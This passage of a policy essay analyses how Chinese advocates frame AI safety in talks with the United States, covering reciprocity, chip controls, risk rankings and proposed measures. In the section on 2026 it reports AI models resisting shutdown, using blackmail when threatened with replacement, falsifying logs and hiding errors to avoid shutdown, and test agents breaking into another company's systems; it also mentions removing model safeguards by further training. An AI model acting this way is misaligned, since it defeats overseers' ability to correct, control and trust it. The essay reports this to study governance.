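Yao Xu and colleagues, at the same Fudan centre as Cai, sort risks by how much is at stake. In *全球人工智能治理趋势* (2026) ("Trends in global AI governance"), they call for red lines for a few grave dangers, including systemic loss of control over highly autonomous systems and AI attacks on power grids or financial systems. In less sensitive areas, they prefer flexible rules that leave room for innovation. They also advise governments to lower their expectations and look for "reciprocal negative constraints" (互惠的负向约束), under which each side would refrain from certain acts, starting with disinformation, cyberattacks and the misuse of models. A promise not to use AI for an attack hardly limits developers, because it forbids a use without restricting the capability. Such a promise is therefore easy to reconcile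 with development rights, but it doesn't address systems that are dangerous even when nobody misuses them.

### Who writes the rules and who faces inspection

In Cai's view, the United States is turning its technological lead into power over the rules. Those rules affect the income of Chinese companies, which have to satisfy foreign regulators when they sell abroad. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society, who attended the 2026 conference in Shanghai, found that Chinese users pay little for text-based AI and that a growing share of Chinese laboratories' revenue comes from abroad.

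In Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026), Zhang Yue argues that companies pay for two systems of evaluation if each country insists on its own. Zhang wants the two countries to recognise each other's standards for watermarks, labels on AI-generated content, privacy protection and safety testing. Dialogue would then support development fairly directly, because a Chinese company would save money on each test it did not have to repeat. However, American regulators would first have to trust Chinese test results.

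Critics in the United States accept that taking part gives China influence, and see that influence as the problem. Wong (2026) argues in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that a country can set standards and strengthen its technological lead at the same time. In the DigiChina forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offers a related explanation for Xi's new attention to safety. While Chinese models lagged, decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern. Now that those models are approaching the frontier, China needs to engage with other countries' concerns to lead credibly. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

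Reciprocity is supposed to ensure that China can inspect others as well as be inspected. The principle alone would allow Chinese experts to examine models in American laboratories while American experts did the same in China. Cai nevertheless objects to intrusive audits, presumably because they would expose what makes a company competitive. Mutual audits would be reciprocal, so her objection comes from her concern for development. But without access to models or training records, neither government could easily check a promise about how the other's companies train their systems.

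Even modest exchanges reveal information about each country's AI. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former US officials say that safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A suspicious official in Beijing fears this. An advocate can answer that China would learn the same about the United States, and might learn more than the United States would from an even exchange of testing methods, since American companies have the stronger models.

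Both governments now describe the relationship they want as reciprocal. In September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun tied the AI dialogue to "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", Xinhua reported in *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "balance and reciprocity", ChinaTechNews reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The shared word is little evidence that the two sides agree, because Cai means that neither country should judge the other by its own tests, whereas Bessent was describing relations with China as a whole.

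Openness is harder to reconcile with talks between two governments, which exclude every other country. When a journalist asked Guo whether the dialogue with the United States would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, he replied that China wants the United Nations to remain the main channel, and presented the bilateral talks as one path among others. Cai's third principle has the same purpose, since it allows China to negotiate with the other leading AI power while still claiming to defend the countries excluded from the talks.

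### How advocates treat the chip controls

In January 2026 the Trump administration approved limited exports to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, but has kept controls on more advanced designs, the news site Domino Theory reported in May. Stan (2026) wrote in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the licensed chips were still not reaching China in September. Practitioners in Shanghai told Graylin that Huawei's chips were roughly two generations behind the leading foreign ones. Chinese companies still train their best models largely on advanced foreign hardware, which they access through partners outside China.

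Cai's essay treats relief from these controls as separate from safety talks, though advocates could also make it a condition of the talks or put it on the agenda. She does not mention export controls by name, and she expects the United States to keep control of key technologies. In her view, serious cooperation starts with accepting that competition will continue. She objects to guardrails that would create "new technology barriers", which leaves the existing barriers to other negotiations. Cai discussed American restrictions in an August interview about technology policy, Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026).

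Zhang goes further and proposes that the two countries draw up "competitive red lines and a cooperation list". Strict restrictions would remain on advanced chip design, military AI and other highly sensitive technologies, and cooperation would expand in safety, basic science and technical standards. Yao and colleagues are more critical of export controls, which they think can raise the cost of working across borders and narrow the choices of smaller countries. They still recommend cooperation on shared risks.

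Companies have been more willing to raise the two subjects together. The request Graylin heard most often in Shanghai was for the United States to remove Chinese firms from its sanctions and export-control lists. Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying against designations they consider unjustified. His contacts described removal as an easy way to show good faith, so it was a request rather than a precondition. Huawei was not part of the request because it has accepted that its listing is permanent.

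Several of these contacts also argued that the chip controls make AI less safe. If the United States really cared about safety, they said, it would give Chinese laboratories more computing power, because laboratories that are short of it are more likely to cut corners. They have a point, since testing requires computing power. But Graylin also found that these laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with government rules, so extra chips would make thorough testing easier without giving them a reason to do it. If a laboratory that used 2 per cent of its computing power for safety tests (an invented figure) doubled its supply of chips and kept the same share, it would do twice as much testing, but it would also put twice as much computing power into everything else, including more capable models.

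Chips are on the agenda between the two governments. The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) listed export restrictions among the disputes before the September summit in Washington, along with American accusations that China copies US models, which China denies. Roytburg names looser chip controls as one of Xi's top requests at the summit.

The two governments also held their first AI dialogue under their mechanism for economic and trade consultations, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same round of talks covered tariffs. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, opposite Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Public accounts of the round do not describe chip relief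 as a condition for discussing AI risk. But the same people discuss AI risk and negotiate over trade, so they could easily exchange concessions in one area for concessions in the other.

### The charge that safety becomes a bargaining chip

Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, thinks China sees American interest in talks as a chance to win concessions that would help it close the gap in AI. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, wants Washington to consider loosening the chip controls in exchange for a safety pact, because they have not prevented China from building powerful AI. Domino Theory reported both views.

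Linking the two subjects is risky for China. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a channel for reporting AI accidents is worth 20 to each country and that chip relief is worth 30 to China. If the United States loses 10 by granting relief, a joint deal leaves China with 50 and the United States with 10, so both gain. If it loses 25, the deal leaves the United States 5 worse off, and it will refuse. China can then either give up the channel or drop its demand for relief. If the United States expects China to drop the demand, it has no reason to grant relief even when it would lose little by doing so.

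Linking safety work to access to chips also weakens the claim that safety is a condition of development. If safety work helps China to grow, China should want to do it without getting anything in return, and an official who asks for chips in exchange is treating it as a burden. Advocates can avoid this contradiction by asking for safety measures in return, since restraint by one country achieves much less than restraint by both. Cai's principle of reciprocity takes this approach, exchanging incident reports for incident reports and testing methods for testing methods.

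Graylin describes sceptics as objecting that Chinese offers in general require little of Beijing and a lot of Washington. He thinks they are right about China's motives but wrong about the consequences. He considers an arrangement worth having if it improves on the present situation and creates a new way to check what the other side is doing. He cites the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union concluded while expecting to remain adversaries. A shared vocabulary for AI incidents easily meets both conditions. His proposal to remove a few Chinese firms from US lists on a trial basis is more doubtful, because Washington could relist them later but could not take back what they had learned or built in the meantime.

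### Whether a right to develop rules out costly limits

The 2023 initiative refers to *equal* rights to develop AI, and a limit that applies to every country can be consistent with equality. A government might still reject any expensive safety measure as a violation of its right, but the initiative's wording does not require it to.

Whether a common limit is compatible with China's right to develop AI depends largely on its form. Suppose American systems score 95 on some scale of capability and Chinese systems score 90. A freeze would apply to both countries equally but preserve the American lead. A ceiling of 100 would let both continue up to the same level, giving China a chance to catch up. An advocate could therefore use the language of development rights to defend some common limits, though a ceiling would be much easier to defend this way than a freeze.

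Advocates can also reply that they already accept limits. Cai is willing to discuss red lines for AI in nuclear command, and Yao and colleagues want some lines that nobody may cross. These examples are inconclusive because the limits mostly forbid things that earn AI companies nothing. A rule that delayed a profitable model would better test advocates' willingness to accept limits.

The official texts offer no way to distinguish a justified rule of that kind from an abuse. Xi opposed "overstretching" national security without explaining how far the concept may stretch, and China's own doctrine extends it to inequality and pollution. A Chinese official who dislikes a proposed limit can call it overstretch, and an advocate who relies on the same texts will struggle to prove otherwise.

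### How the argument sounds in Washington

In May, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead in AI, and that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of this lead, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. McGuire instead suspects that Beijing is seeking concessions, but also wants the United States to keep its lead and favours tighter chip controls for that purpose.

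The American AI company Anthropic also supports tighter controls. In a policy memo in May, it argued that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release products sooner and spend less time making them safe. Paul Triolo replied that Anthropic had not explained how cooperation on safety would survive the diplomatic damage. He expects technical talks to become harder under a strategy that presents Chinese progress as the product of loopholes and illicit copying.

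Cai's essay gives little support to the suspicion that China is using safety talks to try to get chips, but Xi's requests in September and the companies' lobbying give it considerable support. The language of rights adds to the problem because, while it reassures officials in Beijing that talks will not hold China back, it also reminds Americans of China's complaints about export controls.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that the two governments keep export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the talks. Zhang's proposal from the Chinese side is similar on chips. Talks on those terms could begin without a quarrel over trade, but they would not remove any barrier that Chinese companies face today. An advocate in Beijing would have to defend such talks by pointing to an unknowable number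 of restrictions that the United States might otherwise have added.

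## Which risks the framing lets advocates name

Advocates can put some dangers on the agenda for talks with the United States far more easily than others. The severity of a danger matters less than how many of the Party's concerns it touches and who would be to blame for it. A large cyberattack, for example, costs money, alarms the public and weakens the state. The attacker is a criminal or a foreign power, so an official can act against the threat without questioning any Chinese policy.

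| Risk | Who would be to blame | How well it fits the doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and fraud | Criminals, foreign states | Very well |
| Terrorist or biological misuse | Extremist groups | Very well |
| Job losses | Companies and, indirectly, the policy of spreading AI | Fairly well, as a threat to public order |
| Loss of control | Nobody in particular | As a distant danger to prepare for |
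| Unsafe haste to catch up with the United States | Chinese laboratories and planners | Poorly |
| Surveillance and censorship | The state | Very poorly |

This sorting is an interpretation, and most rows have exceptions. But the main Chinese texts from late 2025 and 2026 largely follow the pattern.

### Dangers that come from outsiders

The most detailed of these texts is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. Two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China released it on 15 September 2025: TC260, which writes technical standards, and the national computer emergency response centre. The framework is not binding, but in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, expect Chinese officials to turn parts of it into binding standards quickly, as they did with the labelling of AI-generated content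 after the first version.

The drafters treat weapons knowledge mainly as a terrorism problem. Developers train models on broad collections of text that may include the basics of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and some systems can look up documents while answering. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes the drafters' warning that extremists could use such systems to design, make and use these weapons. The drafters' remedies include keeping sensitive data out of training.

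The drafters treat open-weight models similarly, although this risk starts with products that Chinese companies are proud of. They warn that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, and that flaws in a base model can spread to everything built on it. Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the subject, but are unsatisfied with the proposed remedy, which is to better assess how flaws spread. Blaming criminals lets the drafters name the risk without asking whether companies should release the models.

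In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) tested whether 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu could help with cyberattacks. AI Safety in China reported that testers without expertise who asked for attack code in plain language got working code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and that 9.5 per cent of the outputs could do real harm without changes. CAICT rated two of the models high-risk. Most of the published results are anonymous, however, as Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, observed in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), so readers usually cannot tell which company should fix its model.

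Biological misuse is just as easy to raise. Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, warns that people can strip the safeguards from a model by training it further and then use it to obtain or reconstruct dangerous biological materials. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) argues for talks with Washington in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026) ("AI development, application and governance in China and the United States"), a collection of essays by the centre's AI experts, and singles out biological risk and cyberattacks. She warns that small groups might gain abilities that only state laboratories used to have, and that a government might mistake an AI-assisted cyber incident for a deliberate escalation by its rival. According to Tsinghua AIR, the scientists who met in London in April 2026 singled out the same two risks. These risks suit both the doctrine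 and talks between the two governments, because neither government has to accuse the other.

In an arms control white paper on 27 November 2025, China's central government called the risks from combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses "increasingly prominent". According to AI Safety in China, this appears to be the first policy document issued directly by the central government to highlight that combination. The white paper also covers nuclear, biological and cyber issues, but does not mention how AI might make them worse. On military AI, it calls for weapons to remain under human control.

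### Loss of control as a danger for later

Loss of control fits the doctrine partly because the Party claims leadership over all of Chinese society. It therefore has reason to object to an AI that nobody can direct, even apart from concerns about human survival. Sheehan and Singer describe the fear as one of AI escaping human control, and therefore the Party's control.

Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no definition in Chinese-language writing of "loss of control" (失控, *shikong*) as applied to AI. In ordinary Chinese, the word covers both a machine that stops following its rules and people losing the ability to direct it. An official who agrees that China must prevent *shikong* may therefore be thinking of a faulty robot rather than of people losing control of AI.

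The framework does cover a larger risk. It says nobody can rule out a sudden leap in which AI acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, "vying with humanity for control". But it places this in the future, while it describes job losses in the present tense. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that the first version, from 2024, already included an AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control as an extreme scenario. The second version adds more practical detail. An appendix on trustworthy AI opens with the principle that humans must keep the final decision, and the framework suggests "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations.

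Advocates can also draw on "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维), the Party's term for preparing for the worst case. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains Party officials, applies it to AI in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025) ("From two-stage control to four-stage avoidance"). He asks officials to use safety thresholds, worst-case scenarios and spare capacity to plan for an AI accident on the scale of Chernobyl. Advocates can use bottom-line thinking to raise the possibility of a catastrophe without claiming that one is likely, but it gives officials no basis for deciding how much to spend on preparing for one.

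In a report on AI safety published on 24 November 2025, CAICT proposed ranking risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It placed loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the "medium-low" class because, although the harm would be very severe, it considered such a loss unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. It still wanted long-term monitoring and technical preparation for that risk. Leaks of personal or business data by chatbots in some industries ranked higher, as a medium priority, because they are already likely, even though they do less damage.

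CAICT's ranking is hard to defend if severity gets full weight. In an invented example, a data leak does 1 unit of harm and has a 90 per cent chance of happening this year, while loss of control does 100,000 units and has a 0.01 per cent chance. Multiplying harm by chance gives 0.9 for the leak and 10 for loss of control. To rank the leak higher, CAICT must either give severity less weight than this or assume a far smaller chance of loss of control. Its third measure also seems to overlap with the second, since the technology's immaturity is a main reason to think loss of control is unlikely soon.

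Near-term likelihood is also a poor guide because some remedies take a long time to develop. If a remedy takes ten years, researchers who wait until the danger is close will be too late. CAICT's call for technical preparation partly meets this objection. It is also sensible for a testing institute to start with coding models, since it can examine them now, whereas nobody can convincingly test a system that does not exist yet.

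### Whether 2026 has changed the ranking

CAICT's reasons would be weaker if the technology matured or the danger became more immediate. The institute's own report of January 2026 includes some evidence of danger. In an experiment by Palisade Research, an American group, OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 trials. In another test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 84 per cent of runs when it faced shutdown. But these experiments took place in 2025, before the November ranking, so they cannot show that anything has changed since. CAICT also says in the report that global attention is moving from broad risks to problems that hold back industrial use.

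The newer evidence concerns agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent called OpenClaw became popular in early 2026, and Chinese cybersecurity authorities issued several warnings about it. TC260 followed with a 90-page study of 11 threats from agents, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). Most of these threats are practical, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. The proposed safeguards include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which would also help against loss of control. The industry digest *网信产业动态周报* (2026) reported that the standards authority began work in July on a mandatory national standard for agent safety.

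A team from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile has found more worrying behaviour. It put ten leading models in dilemmas where they could complete a task only by doing something malicious, and eight misbehaved in more than 65 per cent of cases. Some agents falsified logs and hid errors when they expected to be shut down, and better reasoning did not reduce the misconduct. The researchers designed these situations to provoke bad behaviour, so the figures are a poor guide to how often it happens in ordinary use. The results still weaken the case for treating loss of control as a concern only for the era of AGI.

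Senior figures have also become more explicit. At the World Internet Conference in November 2025, about 40 Chinese and foreign experts, led by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, published a report that described loss of control as a possible threat to human survival. The official summaries of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI. By July 2026, Xi was speaking of keeping AI under human control.

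At the end of that month, *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, published an interview with Xue Lan of Tsinghua, which Pekingnology (2026) translated. Xue sorts AI risks into misuse, loss of control and effects on society as a whole. He calls loss of control "the most concerning one" and thinks that it and misuse have already begun to emerge. He is particularly worried about a cycle in which AI keeps improving itself without human engineers, because nobody could know how capable it would become. He wants to avoid that stage altogether.

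Xue's order is almost the reverse of CAICT's. If loss of control has begun to emerge, being unlikely in the near term is no longer a good reason to rank it below chatbot leaks. But Xue did not give an example, and he may have had misbehaving agents in mind. The paper he signed with Bengio and colleagues warns of an *irreversible* loss of human control, which is a much stronger claim. Chinese regulators now treat misbehaving agents as a current problem, and loss of control has clearly become more prominent in public statements. There is much weaker evidence that irreversible loss of control has become a high priority for regulators, and it is unclear whether CAICT would still call it medium-low.

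### Risks from China's own choices

China's efforts to catch up with the United States could make AI less safe if laboratories cut testing to release models sooner. The *People's Daily* interviewer came close to this subject when she asked Xue whether China's collective memory is shaped more by a fear of falling behind. Xue agreed that the concern exists but moved on to China's responsibility as one of the leading countries. Neither asked whether that fear could lead to accidents.

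In the Tsinghua collection, Xiao Qian criticises the American narrative of AI as a race to be won and asks Washington to change its thinking. She says both countries have a duty to reduce risk, but doesn't ask Beijing for a similar change. In the same volume, Lu Chuanying, now at Tongji University, compares the two countries' paths to AGI. He associates the American path, which concentrates on ever stronger models, with ethical and safety disputes. He sees coordination costs and uncertainty about the speed of breakthroughs as the weaknesses of the Chinese path, which spreads AI through the economy, so the danger he identifies for China is going too slowly.

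Advocates can name racing as a risk when both countries are doing it. Qi Haotian of Peking University, also in the collection, writes that neither country will show weakness in military AI and that each new deployment pushes the other to match it. Either could win the race and still lose its security. He considers this rivalry worse than the classic security dilemma, in which states arm themselves only to keep what they have, because both countries are trying to change the situation in their own favour. He could describe his own government's aims this frankly partly because he said the same of the United States.

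Advocates can also name the side effects of domestic policy if they present them as effects of AI. The framework says that AI reduces the value of labour and the demand for traditional workers, although spreading AI through the economy is government policy. It also lists "disorderly construction" of computing centres, which uses up electricity, land and water. Unemployment and waste fit within the principle because they threaten public order and growth.

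The framing gives advocates much less room to discuss the state's own use of AI against citizens, which officials can defend as a matter of political security. Legal scholars have found a narrow way to raise the subject by writing about lawful and unlawful power. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants a comprehensive AI law that would stop AI from improperly expanding the power of public bodies as well as private ones. In April 2026, scholars at Nanjing University proposed a basic law that would ban large-scale unlawful surveillance and restrict how the state uses AI. The ban would not cover surveillance that has a legal basis. Still, the scholars published the proposal, so at least some people in China can raise the subject.

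### Political content under the name of safety

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group, argued in 2025 that Western researchers were too quick to believe that China shares their idea of AI safety. His main evidence is a set of standards for generative AI that took effect on 1 November 2025. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it at least monthly, and guard against 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" listed first. One of the bodies that drafted the standards helped write sample questions, which treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and negative foreign opinion of China as a possible risk to national security.

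Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Those from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work. Alibaba's recommended some but also promoted government initiatives. Zhipu had signed a pledge on AI safety that Western researchers cited as a sign of agreement, and ten of the pledge's 17 signatories had contributed to the standards. Colville adds that some people who work on AI safety count authoritarian control of information, which Chinese regulators treat as part of *anquan*, among the catastrophic risks of AI.

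The best reply is that Chinese work on frontier AI risks has grown alongside the censorship. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, found both concerns in an earlier TC260 document. Its drafters wanted providers to be wary of models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, and to suspend users who entered illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row. A database kept by Concordia AI lists more than 700 technical safety papers by Chinese authors from April 2023 to November 2025. The framework's passages on weapons and loss of control appeared after Colville's article. In July 2026, Fudan University published a report on risk in an age of superintelligence.

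This reply counters the suggestion that Chinese concern about frontier risks is empty, but it does not refute Colville's point about priorities. Sheehan and Singer, whose earlier work he criticises, write that control of politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules. CAICT similarly found that foreign evaluations emphasise frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese ones focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

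The two kinds of *anquan* may conflict. ChinAI reported that CAICT and the company Ant Group found sensitive content in 6 per cent of the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote before answering, and that they called this a new type of content security risk. In its January report, CAICT also describes reading a model's written reasoning as a way to catch deception. If a developer trains a model to keep forbidden subjects out of its reasoning, the model may learn to leave out other things too, which would make the reasoning a less reliable record.

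Dong Ting of CISS argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025) that defining AI risk has become a field of international competition. In her account, American talk of existential risk from frontier models presents Silicon Valley's companies as both the source of danger and essential partners in controlling it. Europe stresses ethics, where it can extend its experience of regulation. China calls AI safety a "global public good", which challenges Western dominance. Dong's essay, which *China Daily* published, thus treats her own country's language as strategic too.

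She adds that a constructed risk can still be real, and that solid research and emergency plans remain necessary. She also concludes, less convincingly, that countries should give up on a single framework and test different models of governance in practice. That could work for chatbots and labour policy, but it would work badly for an engineered pathogen or a system beyond human control, because one country's failed experiment would harm all the others.

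### What silence can prove

Dong does not answer the question in her title. She mentions mass unemployment, algorithmic discrimination and a takeover by superintelligent machines as candidates for the greatest risk, but not surveillance by governments. This doesn't mean she thinks such surveillance is harmless, because an author who leaves out a risk neither denies it nor says how serious it is. A denial would be a claim that others could check and dispute. Lu came close to denying the risk of losing control when he traced some of the fear of it to science fiction. CAICT accepted that risk and ranked it low.

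Leaving a risk out of a document may mean little. The white paper linked AI only to chemical weapons, but Chinese government bodies have discussed AI's biological and nuclear dangers elsewhere, and the framework's drafters had done so two months earlier. AI Safety in China suggests that the government singled out chemical weapons simply to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemical safety it had recently hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. CAICT's November report did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear misuse, although the institute's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed the issue's importance.

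Ding once inferred too much from a gap of this kind. CAICT's first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included questions about a model's desire for power and hostility to humanity, but an update in early 2025 covered only false statements by models. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*, he repeated his earlier observation that the tests were shrinking in scope. He later withdrew it after finding detailed tests of coding models that he had missed.

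A scholar's silence about a risk is weaker evidence of a lack of concern when the subject is dangerous to discuss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a group of scholars worry about state surveillance by AI. Nine in ten of the worried scholars keep quiet because the subject is risky, and the unworried scholars all stay silent because they have no reason to raise it. A silent scholar then has a 47 per cent chance of being worried. Now suppose that half of the group worry about biological misuse, which anyone may discuss. If only two in ten of the worried scholars stay silent, along with nine in ten of the rest, a silent scholar has an 18 per cent chance of being worried.

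Blame can keep a subject out of talks even when both governments care about it. In her essay for the June 2026 collection, Dong notes that AI dialogues between Chinese and American experts have covered military AI, frontier models, biosecurity and cybersecurity, but have hardly touched disinformation. She observes that elsewhere it usually comes up as an accusation. She proposes treating it as a shared problem of time, since both governments need a few hours to check a fake video before they react. Domestic surveillance is harder to recast this way, because an advocate has no outside culprit or shared emergency to point to and so can't raise it without criticising the state.

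## Which measures the framing lets advocates endorse

Advocates mostly give a measure less support the more it would burden Chinese developers. Naming a danger does not burden developers, but a remedy may do so heavily. A telephone line between two ministries would hardly affect them, while a ban on publishing their best models would take away one of their main advantages. The clearest evidence comes from Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS, who both published proposals in 2026 for talks with the United States.

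### Contact points, shared terms and testing methods

*AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026), published in May, called for more expert dialogue on frontier AI risks, better communication about major incidents, joint discussion of safety testing, and confidence-building measures in military AI and cyber stability. Nearly all of these measures consist of talks, which place little burden on developers. Xiao connected the proposals to development by warning that "excessive securitisation of technology" can fragment global innovation.

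After AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, Xiao cited the incident as a reason for China and the United States to keep talking. By September, her proposals were more specific. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), she proposed emergency contact points between government agencies, which could later become a mechanism for crisis communication. She also suggested that the governments could draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities and that a joint technical working group could meet regularly. For malfunctions of frontier systems, she saw room to converge on evaluation methods, incident reporting, risk classification, "predeployment testing expectations" and responsible release practices.

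The last two items go beyond what Xiao asked for in May. If two governments expect a developer to run certain tests before release, the tests could delay a product by weeks or months. But she does not propose an authority to enforce the expectations or a rule for models that fail the tests.

Sun's proposals appeared in June in the English edition of the centre's essay collection, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). He wants a tiered classification of AI risks that many countries could accept, covering loss of control, biosecurity and deepfakes, among others. He hopes this would turn China and the US from technological competitors into "co-risk bearers". Several of his other proposals would spread AI rather than restrain it, so they are already a form of development and don't need to be reconciled with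 it. He suggests joint pilot projects in climate monitoring and disease forecasting, and recommends sharing open-source technology with poorer countries.

The proposals have changed since January 2024, when two Tsinghua researchers, Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng, published an article available in English from CSIS as *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*. They suggested a common text on principles, exchanges on how to identify AI-generated media, joint work against crime and terrorism, and restraint in using export controls. They saw some science fiction and romanticism in the idea that superintelligence would wipe out humanity. Their list did not include tests before release or a channel for incidents, both of which Xiao now supports.

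Shared terminology is the least demanding measure, and advocates have worked on it for years. CISS and the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, have held 14 rounds of Track II talks since October 2019 and produced three reports on AI terms. Shared terms matter for an incident channel because, without them, each side will decide for itself what counts as an incident. In September the two governments agreed to set up such a channel (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Two months later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

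Even if a channel is cheap to run, using it has drawbacks for a company that has to report a failure. At a Brookings event covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan suggested starting with "selective sharing", which could include discussing incidents that are already public. Companies would readily accept this, but a warning based on public information usually comes too late to be much use.

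### Where the two countries' documents overlap

Xiao and Sun write partly for Americans, so their proposals may differ from what Chinese institutions tell one another. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) helps check for this difference because it examines documents that governments, companies and a few legal scholars wrote mainly for domestic readers. It covers 30 Chinese and 14 American documents and excludes international declarations.

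The researchers read each document line by line in its original language, extracted 430 passages, and labelled them by risk and by approach to governance. Two researchers then independently graded how much the countries overlapped on each topic. "Strong" meant that nearly all the material agreed, "moderate" that it partly agreed but had important differences, and "weak" that most of it diverged.

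| Overlap | Approaches to governance |
|---|---|
| Strong | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
| Moderate | Evaluations, adversarial testing, external audits, licensing or registration, watermarking |
| Weak | Risk assessments, disclosure, liability, pilot schemes, limits on inputs such as data and computing power |

Agreement was strongest on measures that cost developers little, and limits on computing power were in the group with the weakest agreement. But cost doesn't explain the whole ranking, because agreement was weaker on risk assessments than on licensing, which usually costs more.

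The moderate group also obscures differences between the two countries. Both countries' documents supported testing models, but Chinese evaluations focused more on political content, much as CAICT found. American documents treated outside auditors as desirable, but Chinese ones treated them as an option for companies that can't test their own systems.

Siddiqui and colleagues recommended that the governments discuss dangerous capabilities and the spread of models to non-state actors. They left compute thresholds and model registration to Track II talks, where experts could compare experience without committing their governments.

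The study reflects the state of debate in early 2024. Much of the American material came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. The researchers did not calculate a formal measure of how consistently they labelled the passages. They also note that a topic on which two countries agree is not necessarily the most valuable one to discuss. Still, the moderate score for licensing suggests that burdensome measures had some place in Chinese debate even then.

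### Red lines and company promises

A red line costs companies little if it forbids something they don't sell. In November 2024 Xi and Biden agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Sun wants Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle, and suggests extending it to other strategic weapons. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, partly because AI may have benefits there. Instead he would break the decision to use a nuclear weapon into steps, identify the risk at each step, and look for limits that China and the United States could both accept.

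Red lines for the models themselves can cost developers more. At one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, held in Beijing in 2024, scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere issued a statement that AI systems must not, among other things, replicate autonomously or deceive regulators. A developer can easily accept such a line while its models are far from crossing it, but complying becomes expensive when a profitable model comes close.

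On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, endorsed safety commitments from China's AI Industry Alliance. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), they agreed to fund dedicated safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, allow more outside oversight, and support research on frontier safety, especially for agents and robots. CAICT, which works closely with the alliance, asked them to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were keeping these commitments.

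The 2024 commitments are voluntary and put less emphasis on risk thresholds than those that companies, three of them Chinese, had made at the AI summit in Seoul in May that year. They were easy to reconcile with development because, without a threshold, a firm could fund a safety team, run every test it had promised and then release the model whatever the results. Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 framework went further by setting yellow and red lines, but the lab couldn't bind any company to them.

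### Open-weight models as the hardest case

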